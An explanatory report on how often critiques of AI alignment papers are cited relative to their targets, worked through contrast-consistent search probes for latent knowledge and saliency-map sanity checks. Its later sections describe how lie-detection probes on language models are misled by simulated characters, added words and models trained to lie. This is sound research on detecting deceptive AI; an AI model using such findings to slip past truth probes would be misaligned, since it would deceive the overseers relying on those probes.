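# How Often Critiques of AI Alignment Research Are Cited Compared with the Claims They Challenge

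## How citations to a claim and to its critique are compared

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Papers in the field cite earlier work, often because they use a method or result from that work. A later paper, letter or blog post may challenge an earlier paper, for example by reporting that its method fails an obvious test or that its result holds only under unusual conditions. The paper with the disputed claim is the target paper, and the work that challenges it is a critique, whether or not the challenge succeeds. The question is how often critiques are cited compared with their targets, and whether researchers who rely on a claim mention the critique of it. No published study appears to measure this across alignment research as a whole, so the evidence has to come from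 individual cases and from other sciences.

This comparison matters because researchers rarely test every available method before choosing one. They adopt methods from recent papers. If those papers cite a method without mentioning its known weaknesses, the next project will have the same weaknesses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an example from language model training. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published an equation for how far a model's output shifts when researchers generate several answers and keep only the one with the best score. Later papers used the equation to study over-optimisation, in which a system's score on a learned measure of quality keeps rising after its real quality has stopped improving. Other researchers then showed that the equation gives only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no attempt to recalculate the earlier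 results with the correct values.

### Kinds of critique

Critiques differ in how much of the original claim they refute. In a failed replication, researchers repeat a study and do not find the original result. Such failures can be hard to find out about. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, had nearly 14,000 citations when they wrote, though they do not name the database. One of the method's two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers had to piece together comments scattered across the internet to learn this.

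A critique may instead attack a proof, by finding an error or a counterexample, or supply a missing baseline, meaning a simpler or standard method to compare with the new one. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did both in response to a paper that won an award in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper presented a way to train models while protecting private data. Carlini's group found that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative and that a standard method outperformed it. They also found that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion, so the theorem proved nothing beyond what it assumed.

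Other critiques accept the result but narrow its scope. Several well-known papers, one of them in *Nature*, reported that AI models degrade quickly when they are trained on text or images from earlier models. Critics replied that this happens when each new model is trained only on the previous model's output. They saw little or no degradation with a more realistic mix of real and synthetic data.

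Retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. It hardly exists in machine learning. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and nothing can force its authors to withdraw it. Evidence about retractions therefore has to come from fields whose journals issue them.

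The kind of critique affects how one should read a later citation. Citing a broken theorem as a guarantee is a mistake, but it is still correct to cite the papers on model degradation for a setting with no real data.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the citation ratio, which is the number of citations to the target paper divided by the number to the critique over a stated period. If the target gains 1,000 citations and the critique gains 100 in the same three years, the ratio is 10. The ratio measures how much more attention one paper received than the other, but not whether anyone was misled.

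Total citations favour the target, because a critique always comes later and has had less time to be cited. Comparing average citations per year since publication corrects for part of this. The correction is rough because a paper's yearly citations usually rise and then fall, so a target in its tenth year and a critique in its second are at different stages. Comparing the two at the same age is better where the dates allow it, as they do for some of the work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks.

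Unlike the figures above, the co-citation rate measures how often the same work cites both the target and the critique. It is the share of works citing the target, among those published after the critique appeared, that also cite the critique. The rate cannot exceed the ratio. In the example above, at most 100 of the 1,000 works citing the target can also cite the critique, so the rate is at most 10%. It can be much lower if most works citing the critique do not cite the target.

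Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, calculated this rate for more than 3,000 critical letters in prominent journals. They excluded self-citations and replies to the letters, because people involved in a dispute have their own reasons to mention it. A low rate means that most papers citing the target don't cite the critique, but it is harder to establish why. Citing authors may not have seen the critique, or they may have read it and found it unpersuasive, and Chen and colleagues had no data on who had read which letter.

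A high co-citation rate does not mean that authors heeded the critique. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, read 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and 40 took a negative stance. Of the 468, 404 cited the critique as though it supported the effect. Judged by co-citation rate alone, those 404 articles would have counted as balanced.

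Classifying a citation requires reading the sentences around it. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, offer a workable scheme from psychology. A favourable citation supports a positive claim about the phenomenon, an unfavourable one supports a negative claim, and an equivocal one leans neither way. The rest are unclassifiable, for instance because an author only borrows the original study's procedure. One researcher coded each citation and a second checked it, after which they changed 31 labels (5%). The coding therefore involves judgement, but this evidence suggests that two trained readers usually agree.

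Software can apply a cruder version of the scheme to far more text. For *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (2015), Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl had immunologists label 15,000 citations by hand, then trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier marked 18,304 of 762,355 citations in the *Journal of Immunology* as negative, about 2.4%. The other 97.6% includes neutral mentions, so it does not measure how often immunologists accept what they cite.

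Citation counts can also miss readers whom a critique has persuaded. Letrud and Hernes point out that an author who stops believing in the Hawthorne effect has no reason to mention it, and allow that such people may even be the majority. Counting favourable citations therefore measures what the published literature contains, which matters to anyone who learns from it, but is a poor guide to what the whole field believes.

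Matched controls can partly show whether readers silently stopped citing a paper after a critique. A matched control is a similar paper that received no critique, so its citations provide an estimate of how many the target would have received without one. Chen and colleagues chose controls from the same journal and field, published within a year of the target and with similar citation counts when the critical letter appeared. They then compared citation growth over the next three years. If many readers had stopped citing the criticised papers, those papers' citations should have grown more slowly than the controls'.

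The measured effect of criticism on citations can depend on which papers serve as controls. Catalini and colleagues found that citations to criticised papers declined markedly after the first negative citation, relative to all other papers. But criticised papers are on average more prominent to begin with. After matching on age and earlier citations, the researchers found much the same path in both groups, with only a small relative decline for criticised papers eight or more years later. Even with good matching, citation totals could hide a critique's effect if it drove away some readers and attracted as many others to the controversy.

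### A worked example from fisheries science

A small study of fisheries research shows how far these measures can diverge, with three different ratios describing the same citation gap. Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn (2011) examined seven prominent *Nature* and *Science* papers on fish stocks and their management, along with 24 rebuttals. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* reports that the seven papers had 2,982 citations and the rebuttals had 323.

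| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All seven papers against all 24 rebuttals | 2,982 ÷ 323 | about 9 to 1 |
| Average paper against average rebuttal | (2,982 ÷ 7) ÷ (323 ÷ 24) | about 32 to 1 |
| Average paper against average rebuttal, per year | the study's own figure | 17 to 1 |

The pooled ratio of 9 to 1 is the lowest because it compares each original with the combined citations of more than three rebuttals. Per paper, the ratio is about 32 to 1, since the average original had 426 citations and the average rebuttal between 13 and 14. It falls to 17 to 1 for citations per year, probably because the rebuttals came later. If they had been in print for a little over half as long as the originals on average, that would explain a drop of about this size. The method of averaging could also play a part.

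All three figures are valid, but they measure different things. The pooled ratio is relevant to a reader who wants to know how much criticism of a claim is in circulation, while the yearly ratio is more useful to an author deciding whether to write a rebuttal. Summaries can also easily leave out the units. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, summarised the finding as 17 times more citations, omitting "per year".

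According to The Scholarly Kitchen, Banobi and colleagues also found that articles citing a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original paper, while articles citing no rebuttal accepted the original uncritically. Only 5% of the nearly 3,000 citations were critical. The researchers had to add an unplanned category for articles that cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it attacked. They had expected citations to the seven original papers to decline relative to other articles from the same journal and year, but found no decline for any of them. Rebuttals in *Nature* and *Science*, which averaged 1.7 pages against 7.2 elsewhere, did worse than those in more specialised journals.

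Seven famous papers from one field are too few to support a general rate, and two of the three researchers who studied them, Hilborn and Branch, were counting citations to their own critiques. One of the seven was a 2006 paper by Boris Worm and colleagues, notorious for projecting that all fisheries would collapse by 2048. *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch 2013), a later study of that paper, lists three rebuttals by Hilborn and one by Branch. Their personal interest hardly affects the totals, which anyone can recount, but it is a reason for more caution about how they coded other people's attitudes.

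### Where the counts come from

Citation counts for the same article differ between databases, sometimes widely. *Issue Report* (Nathan, 2026), a May 2026 post on a user forum, listed the counts for one article from 2021: 27 citations in Google Scholar, 20 in Web of Science and 2 in OpenAlex. OpenAlex had filed the article as a preprint (a paper that its authors post online before or without peer review), which may partly explain its low count.

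Google Scholar finds and indexes a wide range of research papers, according to Communications of the ACM, so it picks up many citations that more selective services miss. Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, combines public and proprietary data with software that extracts references from papers' PDFs, so its counts depend partly on how well the software reads reference lists.

OpenAlex is an open catalogue that began from a discontinued Microsoft database. It now draws on many repositories and on Crossref, the main registry of digital identifiers (DOIs) for papers. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex treats a preprint and the later journal version as two locations of one work. A contributor to *Help* (2024), a thread on the same forum, points out that Crossref gives each version its own entry. If OpenAlex fails to match the two versions, the citations can be split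 between them.

OpenAlex has also changed recently, so a count from early 2025 is not comparable with one from 2026, even for the same paper. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared OpenAlex's contents before and after a rebuild in November 2025, for works published between 2018 and 2024. Repository records rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million. Records listed under conferences fell by 42%, which matters in a field that publishes much of its work at conferences. References in journal articles from one large engineering publisher increased by 15%.

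Web of Science is the most selective of the four. Its Core Collection covers journals, conference proceedings and books that meet set criteria of editorial rigour, according to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, which used the database to trace citations to a retracted paper on vaccines. Citations that appear only in preprints generally don't count there. This is a serious gap for AI research, where many papers circulate first as preprints and some are never formally published.

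Coverage is worst for blog posts. OpenAlex creates most new entries from Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and other repositories, so a post without a DOI will often have no entry. A count of zero for such a post may mean that nobody cited it or that OpenAlex has no entry for it. Some critiques are never written up even as a blog post. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm owed its apparent advantage to a badly tuned competitor. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, believing that the field would not value a publication about it.

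A comparison should therefore use only citation counts taken from the same database at about the same time, and should name the database and the date. If no such counts exist, it is better to give no ratio than to calculate one from mismatched counts.

### When leaving out a critique is a fault

Equal citation counts for a paper and its critique would be a poor goal. People cite a paper that introduces a method because they use it, extend it or mention it in a history of the subject, and a critique of one of its claims may be irrelevant to all of these uses. Branch examined 664 papers that cited Worm and colleagues, taken from Web of Science in July 2012, and found that only 73 (11%) mentioned the 2048 projection. Far more referred to the link between biodiversity and what people obtain from the oceans, or to fisheries collapse in general. An author who cited the paper for its material on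 biodiversity had little reason to mention the rebuttals of the projection.

An author is at fault for relying on a claim without mentioning a serious critique of it. A critique is serious, even if it is wrong, when it offers evidence or argument against the particular claim the author uses, in enough detail for a reader to check. Some authors continue to cite a disputed finding favourably, and Hardwicke and colleagues separate those who explain why the contrary evidence doesn't persuade them from those who give no reason. Authors who explain have met their obligation to the reader, and a sentence or two may be enough. Hardwicke and colleagues also left out the year each critique appeared, because articles already on their way to publication could not reasonably have taken account of it.

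Citation counts don't show which papers relied on the disputed claim, so the AI cases also include a small hand check. This means opening six to ten papers from 2025 and 2026 that cite the target paper, and recording whether each relies on the claim and whether it cites a critique. Mentioning the target only as background does not count against a citing paper's authors. How the papers were found must be stated each time, because searching for the target's name turns up different papers from searching for its critics.

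Such a check can show that some papers cite a claim without its critique, and how they do it, but not how common this is. If three papers in a random sample of ten omitted the critique, the true share could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. Papers found through a search are not a random sample, so even that range would be too narrow.

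## Contrast-consistent search and the papers that challenged it

A language model can give a false answer even when its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, contain enough information to work out the right one. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters cannot detect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed reading the answer from the activations instead. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as input. CCS needs no labels showing which answers are correct, and this was much of its appeal to alignment researchers, since future AI systems may answer questions that no person can check.

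Critics responded within months, first in forum posts and then in papers. They questioned how much of the method's accuracy came from CCS itself, whether it worked on very simple sentences, and whether its training objective had anything to do with truth.

### How CCS works

The method starts with a set of yes-no questions. For each one, the researchers write two statements, called a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true. The researchers feed both to the language model and record its activations at the end of each.

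The two sets of activations differ in an uninteresting way, because one comes from text ending in "Yes" and the other from text ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations. In practice, this normalisation also puts the activations on a common scale. Both groups then have the same average, so a simple probe should be less able to separate them by their last word.

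The probe turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers treat as the probability that the statement is true. Call the two numbers for a pair p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. The loss for each pair is the sum of two terms:

- consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

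The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, this loss would let the probe output 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss discourages this by pushing one of the two probabilities towards 0. To answer a question, the researchers average p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and count an average above 0.5 as a yes.

The table works through five possible outputs for the question about cats.

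| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | undecided |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undecided |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

The last row has the lowest loss, although its answer is wrong. The formula doesn't refer to the correct answer, so it doesn't penalize a confident and consistent error. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups but cannot identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better score, so its accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They also described a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, using statements joined by "and". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used this kind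 of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### The original results and claims

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Zero-shot accuracy, which is how often a model is right when simply asked the question, was 67.2% after a correction for models that favour one answer regardless of the question. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%.

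The gain of 4 percentage points is an average over five models. It excludes the sixth, T0, because T0 had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The gain also varied by model. On T5, CCS scored 71.5%, compared with 58.8% for asking the model directly. The average gain on the other four was just under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did slightly worse than asking directly.

The case for CCS also included a test of whether models would imitate errors. Burns and colleagues placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. Most models were unaffected, but the zero-shot accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model did not fall. This fits the idea that the activations still held the right answer when the output was wrong. However, the researchers noted that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the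 unusual format may have caused the drop. Probes also transferred between tasks. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, which suggests that it had found more than a pattern specific to the reviews.

The researchers concluded from these results that a probe has probably found what a model "knows", as distinct from what it outputs, if it assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. They argued that few other features inside a language model are likely to share this property with truth. In a companion forum post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Burns went further and suggested that such methods might one day recover superhuman beliefs from AI systems.

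Burns and colleagues were more cautious in parts of the paper, where they called the work an initial step and acknowledged that CCS can only succeed if the model evaluates whether its input is true. They had not tested any model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

### How much of the accuracy came from CCS

In March 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reported new experiments on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Some of the results supported the original paper. A single CCS probe worked across all the datasets a model could solve and was almost as accurate as separate probes trained on each one.

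Roger tested untrained probes with random values, a baseline missing from the original paper. Their accuracy averaged 75% on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring rule turns a probe that is wrong 75% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time. CCS still did better than random probes, but comparing it with the 50% expected from guessing had exaggerated its advantage.

He then tested whether CCS had found one particular direction in the activations. After training a probe, he trained another that had to use a completely different direction, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy fell only slightly. For UnifiedQA, the second probe scored 91%, compared with 92% for the first. This makes it harder to read off a model's beliefs, because there are at least 20 candidate directions and the CCS loss is little help in choosing between them.

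The probes were also less consistent than they appeared in the paper's main illustration. Roger found that the illustration used the probe's training data. On new questions, the probes' loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything.

Collin Burns replied under the post and agreed with most of it. He thanked Roger for catching the problem with the illustration, which is now captioned as showing training data. But he disputed some of the interpretation, pointing out that an improvement from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors, which is a large margin. He also said that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that the 20 probes might all be sorting statements in roughly the same way. The last point is still a fair objection to counting each probe as a separate notion of truth.

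In the original paper, Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied it to the differences between the two activations in each contrast pair, with no consistency loss, and it scored 70.1%, only about 1 point below CCS. Scott Emmons pointed this out in a forum post in May 2023 and concluded that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs. If so, its success is weak evidence that consistency identifies truth.

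### Failure on simple negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried CCS on plainer material, pairing short factual statements with their negations, as in "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used Meta's LLaMA 30b. Their probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible.

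The probes had mostly learned to detect negation. About half the sentences with a negation were true, as were about half of those without one, so a probe that tracked truth would have averaged near 0.5 on both groups. At the model's last layer, the average was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. Normalisation should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann had applied it in the same way as the original paper.

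This is good evidence that a low loss can go with useless answers, but weaker evidence about CCS as its inventors used it. The published figures come from a probe with an extra layer, while the standard CCS probe is linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the activations. Once the averages are subtracted, a linear probe gives both groups the same average score before the final conversion to a probability, so it cannot separate them as cleanly by negation. However, the authors had tried several kinds of probe and described the outcomes as similar. They also accepted that a better form of normalisation probably exists.

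Levinstein and Herrmann made a more general argument that does not depend on the experiment. If a probe detects whether a statement is "true and commonly believed", the probability of this and the probability of its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", also add to 1. The same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". They concluded that coherence alone cannot separate truth from the many other properties whose probabilities are coherent. Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some of these, but far from all.

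### Why a probe for "banana" satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proved this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They showed that any way of dividing questions into two groups can achieve a perfect CCS loss.

Their example uses film reviews. Each prompt contains a review followed by a statement that it is positive or negative, and these two versions form the contrast pair. The researchers add "Banana" to the end of half the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Now consider a probe with the following outputs:

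| Last word of both versions | p for the "positive" version | p for the "negative" version | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |

In both rows the probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One probability in each row is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. Yet the probe classifies a review as positive whenever the prompt ends in "Shed", regardless of what the review says. The same argument proves the general case. For any yes-no feature of a question, both losses are zero if the probe assigns the feature's value to the first version and the opposite value to the second.

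A probe that only detected the last word would have a high loss, because both versions of a pair end in the same word and it would output 1 for both or 0 for both. To get a low loss, the probe has to combine the last word with whether the statement said "positive" or "negative". Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that language models sometimes represent such a combination as a direction of its own. Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves this direction in place, so the probe can still find it.

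A second theorem extends the result to probes that are not perfectly confident. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the answer, but the sum is still 0.1 away from 1. Doing this for a chosen set of questions can turn the probe into any classifier without changing its loss. The proof requires a small correction to the confidence term, which originally rewards values near 0 but not values near 1.

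These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can always represent them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. CCS could still find knowledge in practice if knowledge happens to be the easiest thing for the probe to learn. But then the reason to trust it would be experience with particular models and prompts, not the argument from the structure of truth.

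### What the probes learned in practice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS probes find in three language models, including T5 from the original study and the much larger Chinchilla. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting values.

With "Banana" and "Shed" added to the film reviews, the probes on Chinchilla identified the sentiment of a review only 50% of the time. In many runs, CCS separated the two words with 100% accuracy. PCA did so as well, which suggests that the problem also affects other methods that look for patterns without labels. A version of T5 further trained to follow instructions was less affected.

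Few real datasets have random words at the end of each question, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of each review, which was random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. They seem to have found a character's beliefs, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

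In a subtler version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task. The other unsupervised methods remained accurate in this version.

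The last test of this kind added nothing artificial and varied only the instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes on Chinchilla became more accurate when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths. If the probes were detecting the model's knowledge, this wording should not matter. A user without labels also could not tell which wording was best.

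These experiments are somewhat harsher than normal use because Farquhar and colleagues reported every run, while Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. But choosing by loss does little to rule out probes for the wrong feature, because a probe for "Banana" can have a loss as low as a probe for sentiment.

Laurito and colleagues later repeated the experiments on other models and found weaker effects. They confirmed that random words mislead CCS. Alice's stated opinion often misled it too, but less than in the original critique, and they could not reproduce the anti-capitalist Alice experiment on any of three models. These results don't affect the critique's theorems, but how often CCS goes wrong evidently depends on the model.

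### Repairing the method

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel out what distinguishes the true statement from the false one and leave what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster pairs with similar averages and normalise each cluster separately, so that the extra word no longer stands out when they train the probe.

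When the prompts contained random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA hardly changed.

Cluster normalisation had no effect on CCS's sensitivity to instructions. CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced a careful professor, compared with 65% and 76% after normalisation. Laurito and colleagues have answered the objection about bananas, but they state that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, so the more serious objection about Alice remains unanswered.

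### What the critiques refuted

The critiques refuted the claim that satisfying the CCS loss is evidence that a probe has found knowledge. The theorems disprove it for the loss itself, and the experiments show that the problem can arise with real models. Adding more consistency requirements might exclude probes that detect an irrelevant word such as "banana", but it would probably not exclude probes that detect a simulated person's beliefs, since those are likely to be consistent too.

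The original accuracy figures still stand, as does the weaker claim that language models contain directions related to truth. Several of the critics' own results support the weaker claim. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, probes trained with labels worked well even when the unsupervised ones predicted Alice's opinion. Roger found that removing one direction from the activations reduced the accuracy of every probe to chance, including those trained with labels. This direction evidently held all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, although it was not the direction CCS had found.

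Other work supports the same conclusion. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes. *Truth is Universal*, a forum post, reports that a later classifier that also reads activations separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. That work started from the failure on negations that Levinstein and Herrmann had found.

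A direction related to truth is not yet a lie detector. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that future methods would continue to confuse a model's knowledge with that of a simulated character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) ran the kind of test the original paper had called for, training 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie.

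In January 2024, a reviewer reached a similar verdict on the CCS work in a post on the forum where Burns had explained it. The reviewer credited Burns with showing that simple experiments could make progress on a problem many had thought too hard to attempt, but called the results somewhat overstated and judged that CCS in its original form no longer looked promising. This assessment seems about right. Researchers still have good reasons to cite the paper for contrast pairs or for the problem it posed, but anyone who cites it as a way to find knowledge stored in a model should mention the critiques.

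### Who cites the critiques

This case has no usable citation ratio because there appear to be no citation counts from the same database and date for the papers by Burns and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues. Aggregator sites list totals for both, but the dates of those totals are uncertain and probably differ. Levinstein and Herrmann's paper also lacks a dated count from its publisher.

Papers that exist in several versions also complicate the citation counts. Laurito and colleagues cite the CCS paper as a 2022 preprint, while Farquhar and colleagues cite it as a 2023 conference paper. Levinstein and Herrmann posted their preprint in mid-2023, but the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2025), is in the July 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies*. *Truth is Universal* dates the same work to 2024. Splitting citations between versions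 could lower the counts for both the claims and the critiques, possibly by different proportions.

Citations of Roger's critique are harder still to count, because it exists only as a forum post. The forum lists 14 incoming links to it from March 2023 to January 2025. Two of these are copies on a sister forum, and six are comments under other posts. Citation databases would probably miss nearly all of them. In the formal literature, Farquhar and colleagues cite the post along with Emmons's post and the work of Levinstein and Herrmann.

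A hand check shows that some later researchers addressed the critiques. Laurito and colleagues mention the findings of Farquhar's team in their abstract and designed their method in response, but they cite neither Roger nor Levinstein and Herrmann. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, cites both the CCS paper and Levinstein and Herrmann, but its reference list alone is not enough to tell whether it relies on the disputed claim.

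A citation to Levinstein and Herrmann may also concern only labelled probes and not CCS, because they challenged both CCS and an earlier paper by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes with labels. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt those labelled probes, the probes scored above 80% on scientific facts but only about 40% on the same facts in negated form. This is the result that *Truth is Universal* discusses.

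The check is too small to estimate a co-citation rate. It covers only one paper from 2025 or 2026, well short of the six to ten needed. The papers came from searches about CCS and lie detection, and people who build lie detectors are more likely than most to know the objections. The check omits recent work on eliciting knowledge without labels, where leaving out the critiques would do the most harm.

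## Saliency maps and the tests some of them failed

Saliency maps are older than CCS and much more popular. Their best-known critique has more than a thousand citations, so this case allows a comparison of citation counts, which the CCS case did not. A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that supposedly drove a model's output. If a model labels a photograph as a bird, the map may highlight the beak and the outline of a wing. People use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, such as whether it predicts disease from the tissue in an X-ray rather than from a watermark.

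*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that some popular saliency methods produce almost the same picture after the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Other methods passed the same tests, and an author who uses one of those without citing the critique has not hidden a problem with the method. The citation counts therefore have to be compared method by method.

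### How to compute a saliency map

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and gives each possible label a score. Let S be the score for the label of interest. The simplest saliency map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each pixel, this is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation works backwards through the network, from the output to the input, in the same way as during training. Other methods modify or build on it:

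- Guided Backpropagation changes the backward calculation. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative. At each of these, the method sets negative gradients to zero, which gives a cleaner picture.
- Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids showing where in the image various features occur. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.
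- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, usually all black, and moves in small steps to the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the real pixel and the baseline.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

Saliency methods can disagree even when they all work correctly. For example, a model might have two inputs and compute the score S = 3a + b. When a = 1 and b = 4, the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so a small change in a affects the score more than the same change in b. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 for a and 4 for b, because those are the amounts they contribute to the total of 7.

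The papers that introduced these methods made strong claims for them. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) described the aim as identifying the pixels that strongly influence a decision. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) claimed that its maps were more faithful to the model than earlier ones, and found that they helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presented Integrated Gradients as a tool for debugging networks and extracting rules from them. All these uses require the map to depend on what the model has learned.

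### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random values. They did this in 17 stages, working back from the layers nearest the output to the input, and compared the map with the original after each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, and ran the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing.

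In another test they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images this network did no better than guessing. A method that gives the same map for this network as for a properly trained one cannot be explaining how images relate to labels. They used CT scans as an example. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns random diagnoses to the scans, it doesn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

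They used four measures of similarity between maps. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels. One kept the signs of the pixel values and the other ignored them. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. The table gives the results for the randomised weights.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
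|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | pass |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | pass |
| Integrated Gradients | object stays visible, but the signs change | mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | almost none | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost none | fail |

SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were random. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing the weight test too, but notes that its map for a random network still looks like a noisy drawing of the edges.

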